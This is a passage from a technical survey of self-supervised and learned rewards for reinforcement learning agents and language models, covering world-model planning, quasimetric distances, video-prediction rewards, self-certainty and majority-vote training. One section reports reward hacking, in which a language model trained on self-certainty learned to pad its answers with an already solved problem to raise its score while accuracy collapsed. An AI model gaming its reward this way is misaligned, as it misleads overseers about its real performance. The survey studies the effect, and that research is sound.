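| Fast LeWorldModel with consistency check | 98 | 90 | 98 | 82 | 92.0 |

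With seven random seeds instead of one, the average success rate was 81.2% for LeWM and 85.7% for the faster model without the check. Planning time over the whole evaluation fell from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. A version of LeWM that jumped 25 steps in a single prediction succeeded only 71% of the time, so predicting further ahead isn't enough by itself.

The consistency check is meant to keep the planner from exploiting the model's mistakes. The model predicts the end of each plan twice, once directly and once through an intermediate state 10 steps ahead, and the planner penalises the plan by the squared difference between the two predictions. But both predictions come from the same network, so they can agree and still be wrong.

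### Training a robot's policy on a goal score

A goal score can also train a policy, so the robot doesn't have to search through plans each time it acts. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and Shen, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot that has to reach the place shown in a photograph. The world model predicts the latent states that would follow a sequence of actions, and a second network scores how compatible those states are with the photograph.

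To train the score, the researchers took an image from a recorded drive and chose a later image as the goal. They then asked the model about the actions the robot really took, and about sequences borrowed from other drives. The target for each score was

−ln(d + ε)

where d is the straight-line distance between the place the actions lead to and the place where the goal image was taken, and ε is a small constant. Halving the distance adds about 0.69 to the score.

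The policy first learned by imitation. For pairs of images from video without action labels, the world model scored 64 typical action sequences, and the policy learned to copy the best one. Wang and colleagues then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model. The policy proposes several sequences, the model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. For example, sequences that end 1, 2 and 4 metres from the goal would score about 0, −0.69 and −1.39. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives training signals of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a reference version.

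On a real robot, the policy reached its goal in 66.7% of trials across six scenarios, compared with 33.3% for each of two imitation methods. If each method had one attempt per scenario, the policy succeeded four times and each imitation method succeeded twice.

Only the policy in Wang and colleagues' approach needs no action annotations, although they say this of the whole approach. They trained the score on positions from wheel sensors and other instruments, which makes it less self-supervised than LeWM's distance. The score also works better when the world model receives the goal image before predicting. On the researchers' own data, the model then picked the right sequence out of five 83.8% of the time, compared with 46.4% when it received the image afterwards.

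The training target has no term for obstacles, so a borrowed sequence that would take the robot through a wall gets the same score as one across open ground. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their method assumes that nearby places look alike, but in a cluttered space a small movement can change the view completely.

### When near is far

The opposite case, where two places look alike but are many steps apart, is a problem for any planner that uses straight-line distance. Suppose a wall runs between the top and middle rows of the lake, with a gap only between squares 3 and 6. The goal is now square 4, directly below the start, and entering square 6 no longer ends the episode.

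| Square | Squared distance to square 4 | Moves to square 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | 0 |

An agent that plans three moves ahead finds no better option than staying on square 1, so it pushes against the wall, but with five moves it finds the way round. A camera above the lake would show almost the same image for squares 1 and 4, and LeWM's training does not require the encoder to place them far apart.

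Latent distance also becomes less informative over long distances when there is no wall. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, write the average squared distance between two states on the same trajectory, k steps apart, as

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k)

B depends on the average positions and the spread of the states, and q measures how much the two states vary together. Once states are far enough apart to be practically unrelated, q stops changing and D levels off. For instance, if LeWM's 192 numbers followed a standard normal distribution exactly, two unrelated states would have an average squared distance of 384, with a standard deviation of about 39. A state 100 steps from the goal would then look much like one 200 steps away.

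Yu and Ye checked this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) and on a task with four rooms. They took pairs of states about 90 to 115 time steps from a goal, with one state five steps nearer than the other. Ranking the states by latent distance put the nearer one first in 53.4% of the maze pairs and 50.3% of the room pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Success rates therefore depend heavily on how far away the goals are. LeWM solved 96% of the block-pushing tasks in Gao and Xu's test but only 40% in Yu and Ye's, where the start and the goal were 75 steps apart. The two tests also used different planners, so distance may not explain the whole drop.

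### Learning distance from the order of events

Recorded trajectories contain information about distance in time, because they show which states came soon after one another. Yu and Ye use this to train a small network on top of a frozen LeWM. They repeatedly pick three states from one trajectory: an anchor, a near state that came later, and a far state that came later still. The network learns a distance d by minimising

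max(0, 1 + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far))

If the near state's distance is 3 and the far state's is 3.4, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero when the far state is at least 1 further away than the near one. The planner then uses d in place of straight-line latent distance. Because the world model is frozen, the latent states that d takes as input don't change.

The two table rows with a learned distance differ in which predicted states the planner scores. H-JEPA stacks several world models that work at different time scales and set subgoals for one another.

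| Planner | AntMaze | Cube | Four rooms | Push-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, latent distance | 18.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 32.7 |
| LeWM, learned distance, last states only | 58.7 | 63.3 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 63.0 |
| LeWM, learned distance, all states | 48.3 | 4.0 | 81.3 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| H-JEPA with three levels | 73.3 | 60.0 | 96.0 | 17.3 | 61.7 |

The learned distance nearly doubled the average success rate with only 0.18 million extra parameters, compared with 21.6 million for three-level H-JEPA. On Cube, Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon, so the new distance may not explain all of the gain on that task. Without Cube, the average still rose from 32.9% to 62.9%, nearly the same as the rise across all four tasks.

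The 4% result on Cube shows how an agent can do badly by seeking progress at every step. The robot arm has to approach the cube and prepare its grip before it can move it. Yu and Ye suggest that these preparatory states count as far from the goal, so a planner penalized for distance at every step avoids them. If only the final state is scored, the planner can pass through them without a penalty.

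The learned distance ranked the nearer state first in 67.7% of the maze pairs and 61.5% of the room pairs, clearly better than latent distance. However, the recordings came from runs that the learned distance had guided, which may have favoured it. The training rule also assumes that later means further away. If an agent walks from square 1 to square 2 and back, the rule pushes square 1 away from itself, which is impossible. The distance d is also symmetric, so it can't represent a one-way trip.

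Other researchers have tried different repairs. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) trains a directional distance using the number of steps from an earlier state to a later one. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) keeps the straight-line distance but adjusts the encoder during training so that the distance better reflects differences that matter for the task.

### Quasimetrics

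The number of steps on the shortest route is a particular kind of distance, called a quasimetric. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, define it as a function d that is never negative and satisfies

d(s, s) = 0 and d(s₁, s₃) ≤ d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃)

The inequality holds for shortest routes because a detour through s₂ can't be shorter than the shortest route. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ between the two directions. On the original lake, the agent can get from square 5 to square 8 in one move, but it can't get back because the episode ends on 8.

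Tongzhou Wang and co-authors turned this definition into a learning method, Quasimetric RL, in 2023. They use a network that satisfies the inequality by design and train it to make distances as large as possible, while keeping d(s, s′) to at most 1 whenever the data contain a single step from s to s′. On the lake with the wall, the detour from square 1 to square 4 takes five steps, so the distance between them can be at most 5. Training pushes the distance up to that limit, so with enough data it equals the true number of moves.

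The inequality also lets the agent combine trajectories. If one trajectory goes from 1 to 3 and another from 3 to 4, the steps in each limit the length of that part of the route, and the network can work out the distance from 1 to 4 even though no trajectory covers the whole route.

A weakness is that the condition applies only to steps in the data. Yamada and colleagues add estimates of where short combinations of actions can take the agent. Their example is a simplified car that can turn and drive but can't slide sideways. If it turns, drives forward, turns back and reverses, spending half a unit of time on each move, it ends up 0.25 units to the side after 2 units of time. Driving 0.25 units forward takes only 0.25 units of time. Reaching a parking position beside the car can therefore take eight times as long as reaching one the same distance ahead, even with no wall in the way. A related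 method, EikQRL, assumes equal speed in all directions, so it would treat the two trips alike. On OGBench, a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, Yamada and colleagues report that their method outperforms or rivals earlier quasimetric methods.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

An agent can also learn how likely a goal is to follow from an action. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a network to pick out the state g that really came later in a trajectory from states drawn at random. The loss is

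−ln [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, g′) ]

where f is the network's score and the sum runs over the real future state and the random ones. The best possible score is ln p(g | s, a) − ln p(g), up to an offset that doesn't depend on g. It is therefore high when the action a makes the goal much more likely than usual. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for whatever goal it receives.

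This method's score is a learned prediction of the future, although the method doesn't imagine a sequence of steps. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) showed that the method works much better with deeper networks. Most reinforcement learning systems use networks of two to five layers. Increasing the depth to as many as 1,024 layers improved performance on simulated movement and handling tasks by factors of 2 to 50, with no rewards or demonstrations.

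However, the score depends on how the agent behaved while it collected the data. If a wandering agent typically took nine moves from square 1 to square 8, the score reflects those nine moves even though three are enough. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as recovering the behaviour's distance instead of the optimal distance. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) combines learning from long stretches of a trajectory with a network whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so that the agent can also find shorter routes.

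Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, identify another weakness. Contrastive training spreads states evenly through the latent space, so it pushes similar states apart and destroys structure that long tasks need. They instead train a network to predict when the agent will reach the goal. If T is the number of further steps needed after the next action, the value of an action is

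Q = −Σ γᵗ P(T > t)

With γ = 0.9, a goal that is certainly three moves away has a value of −(1 + 0.9) = −1.9, and a goal the agent never reaches has a value of −10. If the agent has an even chance of either, the value is −5.95. An episode that ends after 50 steps without success is also useful data, because it shows that T was greater than 50.

An agent that minimises arrival time has no reason to slow down. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid lunged at its target and fell over when it got there. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues therefore count the goal as reached only after the agent has stayed there for several steps in a row. With 32-layer networks, agents trained this way on long movement tasks that require stability spent 2 to 8 times as long at the goal as agents trained with contrastive learning, and the two methods did about equally well on handling tasks.

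### Where the goals come from

In all of these tests, the experimenters supplied the goals at the end, even when the agent had learned the distance by itself. The reward is therefore internal but extrinsic in the first section's classification, like the penalty for a battery that isn't at 50%.

An agent can choose its own goals during training. LEXA, which Russell Mendonca and colleagues published in 2021, stores the states it has seen and trains a policy to reach random ones from this memory. The policy practises inside the world model, where LEXA rewards it for reducing a learned distance to the goal. A network learns this distance by predicting how many actions separate two states in an imagined sequence, so its training target for the states at steps 3 and 8 is 5. LEXA also trains a second policy to find new states for the memory, rewarding it for reaching states where models' predictions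 differ.

On the lake, such an agent would practise reaching the hole as well as the Frisbee, since both are in its memory. It would learn how to get to either, but it wouldn't prefer one over the other until somebody named one as the goal.

Exploration can also drift away from the task when nobody returns the agent to its starting point after each attempt. *World Models Increase Autonomy in Reinforcement Learning* tested PEG, a successor to LEXA that uses its world model to choose goals it expects to lead to many discoveries. Without resets, PEG tended to linger in unfamiliar places irrelevant to the task and performed poorly. The paper's own method, MoReFree, alternates exploration with trips to the states where the task begins and ends. Inside the world model, the agent practises reaching these states and others drawn at random from its memory.

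MoReFree received no rewards, demonstrations or resets, but on five of six tasks it outperformed methods that had rewards or demonstrations. People still had to specify the starting states and goals. The comparison with PEG suggests that this information mattered a great deal, because goals chosen only for exploration did not keep the agent near the task.

### Generated goals that cannot be reached

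The states in an agent's memory have all occurred, but a generative model can propose goals that the agent has never seen, some of which may be impossible. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied planners that choose such targets as intermediate goals.

The original lake illustrates both kinds of impossible target. No agent can reach square 9, but a generator that has seen the agent on the other eight squares could easily produce a picture of it there. Other targets are impossible only in the current episode. If the Frisbee is on square 6, the agent can't reach a state in which it picks up the Frisbee on square 8, although it could in another episode.

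Zhao and colleagues' main test world contained lava, a monster, and the sword and shield the agent needed to defeat the monster. The agent couldn't drop either item, so once it had picked up the sword, it could no longer reach any state without the sword. For a planner called Skipper, about 3% of the generated targets were impossible to reach from any state, and about 5% were impossible to reach from the agent's current state.

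Even these small rates can matter. If each of a plan's five targets had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, 34% of such plans would contain at least one impossible target. Impossible targets could also be more common among those a planner selects than among those it generates, because an impossible state may look like a convenient shortcut.

A learned distance doesn't automatically catch these errors. Agents usually learn distances between states they have experienced, so the network has had no training on impossible targets and may give them small values. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a separate evaluator to estimate the number of steps, D, from a state s to a target g:

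D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

Here s′ is the next state. D is zero if s′ matches the target, and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. If the target is square 9, a move from 5 to 6 ends the episode before reaching it, so D is infinite. A move from 5 to 4 makes D one more than the estimate for 4, which also keeps rising because no route reaches 9. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so a planner can reject targets it is unlikely to reach in time.

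The training data have to include impossible targets. In the main experiments, half of the targets came from the same episode as the state, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. From the targets in other episodes, the evaluator learns that, for example, an agent holding the sword can't return to a state without it.

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to Skipper and to LEAP, which plans chains of intermediate goals. Both agents then pursued impossible targets less often and did better on new tasks. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an older method that learns from imagined single steps, by rejecting imagined states that the agent couldn't reach in one move.

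The evaluator estimates what the agent can reach with its current policy, so early in training it may reject a difficult target that the agent could learn to reach later. It also has no information about which targets are worth reaching. On the lake, it would reject square 9 but accept the hole, which is three moves from the start.

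## Using a pretrained model's likelihood or confidence as reward

Recordings of skilled behaviour contain information about which outcomes are worth reaching, because they show someone trying to achieve something. If a generative model has learned to predict such recordings, an engineer can use its probabilities as a reward. Researchers have tried this with video models and, in a rather different form, with language models.

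### Video prediction as a reward

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called VIPER. They train a video model on recordings of an expert and then freeze it. A new agent practises the same task, and after each action it receives the reward

r = ln p(next frame | last k frames) + β × exploration bonus

The videos need no labels for the expert's actions. An encoder turns each 64 × 64 pixel image into a grid of discrete codes, and the model predicts these codes, so p is the probability of the codes, not the pixels.

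On the lake, suppose the expert's first move is down in 90% of the recordings and right in the other 10%. Moving down then earns ln 0.9, or −0.11, and moving right earns −2.30. If the recordings showed agents walking into the hole, VIPER's agent would be rewarded for doing the same. But it can't raise the reward for falling into the hole by doing so repeatedly, as a surprise-minimising agent can, because its experience never changes the frozen model.

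The agent gets an exploration bonus because the most probable video may look nothing like a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which practically never happens. An agent that only maximised log-probability would choose heads every time. To match the video model's distribution, the agent also needs a reward for the entropy of what it sees. Escontrela and colleagues approximate this with a curiosity reward such as Plan2Explore's, and they found that the agent's behaviour collapsed without it.

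VIPER was tested on 28 tasks: 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, 7 Atari games and 6 tasks for a robot arm. On the Control Suite and Atari, it performed almost as well as agents trained on the real task reward. On the robot tasks it did better than those agents, because the real reward there arrives only after a long run of correct actions, whereas the video model scores every frame.

### Who made the videos

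VIPER's agent never receives a task reward, but the experts in its Control Suite and Atari training videos were trained on the true rewards, with access to the simulator's internal state, until they stopped improving. The experimenters then recorded 1,000 episodes per task and kept only the top 50 or 100. For the robot arm, a motion planner that could read the full state produced 100 demonstrations of each task. Video models also received a label identifying the task, except those trained on a single robot task.

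The designers' scoring rule therefore shapes VIPER's reward through the choice of videos, so the criterion is extrinsic, as defined in the first section. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that videos of experts in the same setting are not readily available in the real world. The method is most useful if its reward also works in cases the videos don't show. In one test, the video model learned from videos of one type of robot arm doing 23 tasks and another type doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. Its reward could then train one arm to do a task that the videos showed only the other arm doing.

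The model also learns to predict details that have nothing to do with the task. In the Pong videos, the expert's opponent never scores, so once a learning agent conceded a point, the scoreboard showed a number that was not in the model's training videos. The reward became noisy, and the agent played erratically. Covering the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable. With the robot arm, successive frames looked so alike that the model gave a high probability to nothing changing, and the agents learned to stay almost still. This is a form of the dark-room problem, which expert videos alone did not prevent. Using only every fourth frame fixed the arm's behavior.

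### A world model that supplies observations and rewards

VIPER's agent still practises in the real environment or a hand-built simulator. Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, replace that as well. They train a robot's policy inside a world model that generates both the camera images and the reward, using two networks of similar design:

- The text world model receives the starting image and an instruction, such as "pick up the garlic and place it on the plate". It generates a video of the task, frame by frame, until its own "done" signal passes a threshold. The frame at that point becomes the goal picture.
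- The action world model receives the robot's actions and generates the images that would follow, also with a "done" signal.

The reward is the similarity between the current image and the goal picture, plus a bonus of 1 when the action model predicts that the task is done. Tang and colleagues measure similarity with LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. Their formula uses LPIPS itself as the reward, but LPIPS normally measures difference, so the code presumably reverses the sign. Like the rewards in the previous section, this one measures distance to a goal, but here a generative model produces the goal image. The reward uses neither likelihood nor confidence.

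The experimenters trained two kinds of policy, a small network and OpenVLA, a large model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. They then measured success in ManiSkill, a physics simulator. These are averages over four tasks, in per cent:

| Training | Small network, familiar scenes | Small network, new scenes | OpenVLA, familiar scenes | OpenVLA, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
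| Imitation only | 47.5 | 9.4 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning in ManiSkill | 83.8 | 26.5 | 93.0 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning in the world model | 84.7 | 71.2 | 95.0 | 87.4 |

Tang and colleagues report an average improvement of 37.5% in new scenes. The figure is in percentage points, since it matches the mean gap between the last two rows.

The reward doesn't explain all of the gain. Tang and colleagues attribute the gain to the number of training scenes, since policies trained in the world model practised in many and those trained in ManiSkill practised in one. In familiar scenes the two methods differ by only one or two points. Their comparison with two learned rewards that imitate a hand-written one is a better test of the reward, because they adapted both to the same world model. Policies trained with those two rewards learned more slowly and succeeded much less often.

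A shared reward also helped when one policy had to learn two tasks. With two hand-written rewards in ManiSkill, success at picking and placing rose, but success at moving a pepper to a target fell from 77% to 64%. With the world model's reward, success rose on both tasks.

Tang and colleagues call the reward unsupervised, which understates how much it relies on task-specific data. A motion planner produced more than 300,000 trajectories of these four tasks, half of them optimal and each with a written instruction, and the world models were trained on the trajectories from 80% of the scenes. The generated videos also stay stable for only about 300 frames, which rules out long tasks such as folding clothes.

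### Language models that score their own text

Most language-model methods of this kind reward a response for how well it fits the model's own predictions, without planning in a world model. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the text is the state and the next token is the action. The next state is the old text with the token added, so the model doesn't need to predict how the world would respond. Like the rewards above, this reward comes from a trained generative model, but it doesn't depend on imagining the consequences of an action.

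Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive such a reward from the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens. A softmax normally turns these scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues instead read each score as Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after adding token a to text s. The reward for one token is then its score minus the value of the text that results:

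r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and α is a temperature. When the rewards for a whole response are added up, the values of the intermediate texts cancel:

total reward = α ln p(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the ranking depends only on the probability the model assigns to each response. With α = 1, a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 scores −1.82 plus the constant, and one whose three tokens each have probability 0.5 scores −2.08 plus the constant. The total also depends on length. At a probability of 0.9 per token, 100 tokens contribute −10.5 and 200 contribute −21.1, so a longer answer scores lower even if every step is equally sound. The theory avoids this by assuming that all responses have the same length.

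The justification comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training already solves one version of this problem, where the behaviour is the training text. The standard therefore comes from the people who wrote the text, and the reward is reliable only if they wrote nearly optimally for the designer's goal.

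On RM-Bench, a test in which a scorer must pick the better of two responses, the method chose correctly 70.2% of the time. The best of four reward models trained on preference data reached 70.1%, and the best other method that needed no training reached 64.6%. The method's accuracy varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. Guessing would give about 50%.

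Li and colleagues then used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a frozen copy of the same model as the scorer. Training raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they print, the original model starts producing nonsense partway through its answer and the trained model does not, so part of the gain may come from more coherent output.

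A model can improve by learning from its own probabilities because maximising the reward concentrates it on responses to which it already gave high probability. An agent that only matched those probabilities would reproduce the original model and gain nothing. Li and colleagues also prove that the possible loss from imperfect imitation grows with the square of a response's length for the original model, but only in proportion to length after training on the reward. These are upper limits on the loss, so they don't guarantee that a particular model will improve. A second round of training would change nothing, because the trained model is already optimal for the reward implied by its own scores.

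*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that reward models based on token probabilities often generalise worse than those that compute a score from the network's internal representation of a response, when both learn from the same kind of preference data. The probability-based models generalise worse because they rely more on superficial cues in the tokens. For example, a model may give "It is raining" and "rain is falling" very different probabilities, even though they mean the same thing. The result doesn't transfer directly to Li and colleagues' reward, which skips the preference training, but that reward also depends on token probabilities, which is a reason for caution.

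### Self-certainty

A response's probability depends on which tokens the model happened to choose. Self-certainty instead measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens is from uniform, averaged over the response. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use it as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. For one position in the text, with a vocabulary of N tokens whose probabilities are p₁ to p_N,

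self-certainty = −(1/N) Σ ln(N × pⱼ)

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the values would be:

| Probabilities | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 |

The measure has no upper limit. Between the last two rows, the top token's probability hardly changes but the reward nearly doubles, so the reward can keep rising long after the model has settled on an answer.

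Intuitor draws seven responses to each problem and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely, much as Wang and colleagues did with their robot's action sequences. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm that normally rewards correct answers. Zhao and colleagues changed only the reward, replacing correctness with self-certainty. They expect the method to work because language models tend to be less confident on problems they can't solve.

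### Majority vote

When a question has a short final answer, a model can also be its own examiner by answering many times. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model this way on the very questions it will have to answer, without seeing the solutions. *TTVS* (2026) writes out the rule. For N sampled answers a₁ to a_N, the label y* is the most frequent answer, and

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, otherwise 0

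Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model samples five times. If each sample is right 60% of the time, the label is right whenever at least three samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote therefore improves on a single answer, with a correct label 68% of the time. But if each sample is right only 40% of the time, the label is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. More samples widen the gap:

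| Each sample right | Label right, 5 samples | Label right, 25 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

A wrong label reverses every reward when there are only two possible answers, but it does less damage when there are many. If the samples are 7, 7, 9, 12 and 15 and the correct answer is 12, the label is 7 because it is the most common sample. The rewards for both 7s and for 12 are then wrong, but 9 and 15 still correctly get zero.

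According to *TTRL*, the trained model can outperform the majority vote that trained it, and comes close to a model trained on the real answers. This is possible because the labels change during training. What the model learns from questions where its vote is right can help it on other questions, which can make later votes more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues compared correct answers, votes and self-certainty as rewards for a single model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing code, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting what a program will output. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

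| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Voting did about as well as the real answers on mathematics, and self-certainty did slightly worse. Self-certainty did best on code, which none of these models had trained on. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole chain of reasoning and not only the final answer, which leads to longer and more explicit explanations.

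Some of the improvement in these experiments has little to do with reasoning. A smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) began at 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive gibberish. Training on self-certainty raised its score to 71.1%, but it must already have had much of the mathematical ability and lacked a way to present its answers.

### When self-training starts to do harm

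Confidence and agreement can keep rising after accuracy stops improving. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen copy of the original model to compute self-certainty. Around the 100th update, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed.

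This did not happen when the model being trained also served as the scorer, so that the reward changed along with the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an up-to-date scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their figures suggest a more modest benefit. After 10 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on the MATH problems, slightly above its final 79.2% and 61.2%. Between update 10 and the end of training, the model trained on correct answers improved from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH. Self-certainty therefore stopped improving the mathematics scores almost immediately, although the scores on code kept rising.

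Whether training collapses can depend on the details of the method. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it collapsed when they rewarded low entropy instead of self-certainty, and also when they maximised self-certainty directly instead of comparing responses within a group. Li and colleagues also used a frozen scorer and reported no collapse, but they describe their results as initial and give scores only for the start and end of training.

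Voting can fail even without reward hacking. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards it, and its share of the vote grows in the next round. As a rough illustration, suppose each round sets the model's chance of a right answer to the chance that the previous vote was right. With five samples per vote, a 60% chance rises to 68%, 81% and then 95% over three rounds, while a 40% chance falls to 32%, 19% and then 5%.

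If four fifths of the questions start at 60% accuracy and the rest at 40%, average accuracy rises from 56% to 77% in three rounds. An engineer watching only the average would see steady progress, even as the model became almost certain of the wrong answer to a fifth of the questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have since documented failures and collapse in TTRL, and that there is no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

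Several methods try to use more of the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of samples to one answer and discards the rest of the distribution, although the correct answer is not always the most frequent. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong. It also marks some answers as probably wrong, so that the model can learn to avoid them without having to choose one answer as correct. It describes a related method that gives partial weight to several candidate answers and penalises responses in which the model has little confidence.

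Requiring more samples to agree helps against scattered errors but not systematic ones. If the engineer requires at least four of the five samples to agree, a two-answer question passes 42% of the time in both of the cases above. This stricter rule raises the accuracy of the accepted labels from 68% to 79% when each sample is 60% accurate, but lowers it from 32% to 21% when each sample is 40% accurate.

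Correcting a systematic error requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with a tool, which can overturn a wrong majority answer. If three samples give a wrong answer, two give the right one, and each verified answer counts double, the right answer wins by four votes to three. The reward then depends partly on the tool, so it is less self-supervised, but confident errors are also less likely to be rewarded.

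### Rewarding predictions that come true

A model can get that evidence from the world if it has to predict what will happen. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a language model to describe what it will observe after an action, then compares the description with what happened. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form, the action might be "go to sidetable 1" and the next observation a list of the objects on the table. The language model does learn a world model this way, but it uses what it has learned to choose better actions, not to search through imagined plans.

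The training has four steps:

1. The model attempts each practice task several times, and the researchers record every action and what followed it.
2. They discard most of the cases that are easy to predict.
3. For each remaining case, the model reasons in words and predicts the next observation.
4. An existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the prediction and the real observation. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

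Closeness is measured by one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists, so a prediction can earn the full reward even if it uses different words. A confident but false prediction earns nothing, however often the model repeats it. The model also can't raise its score by seeking out situations that are easy to predict, because the researchers collect the cases before this training starts.

The paper tests the method on ALFWorld and on τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs for most rows:

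| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Copying the exact wording of the next observation | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for well-formed output only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Reward for accurate prediction, 0 or 1 | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Accurate prediction, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The row for well-formed output is a control. That model trained on the same data for the same time, so neither extra practice nor better formatting explains much of the improvement. To check that the predictions had become more accurate, the researchers also asked two people to judge 400 of them without knowing which model had made each one. The share that captured everything important rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench.

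An agent can still exploit a reward that checks its predictions against reality if the check is poor. When the researchers replaced the embedding comparison with a much larger language model as judge, the judge sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. They report that rewards of 0 or 1 were harder to exploit than graded scores between 0 and 1, but the evidence is mixed. With the larger model as judge, ALFWorld success was 14.5% with 0-or-1 rewards and only 3.6% with graded scores. On τ²-Bench, graded scores did slightly better, at 33.7% versus 31.3%, but the difference was within the error bars.

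The choice of cases mattered at least as much. When the researchers kept all the easy cases, success on ALFWorld fell to 2.9%, far below the untrained model. They attribute this to the weak model that collected the data, because 43% of its actions were invalid and these dominated the reward. With cleaner data from scripted actions, keeping the easy cases did much less harm.

Even with a reliable check, an accuracy reward depends only on whether the model predicts the outcome correctly, not on whether the outcome is good. On the lake, correctly predicting a fall into the hole would receive a reward of 1, the same as correctly predicting that the agent reaches the Frisbee. Somebody else still has to specify the goal. In ALFWorld, prediction alone brought the model to 32.6%, and it reached 87.9% only after the researchers also rewarded it for completing the tasks.

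## What a learned reward assumes about the world

An agent can learn exactly how the frozen lake works and still have no reason to prefer the Frisbee to the hole. Better formulas for curiosity or control would not help, because the two squares have the same role in the lake's dynamics. To prefer one, the agent needs something from outside those dynamics.

### Why dynamics alone cannot separate the goal from the hole

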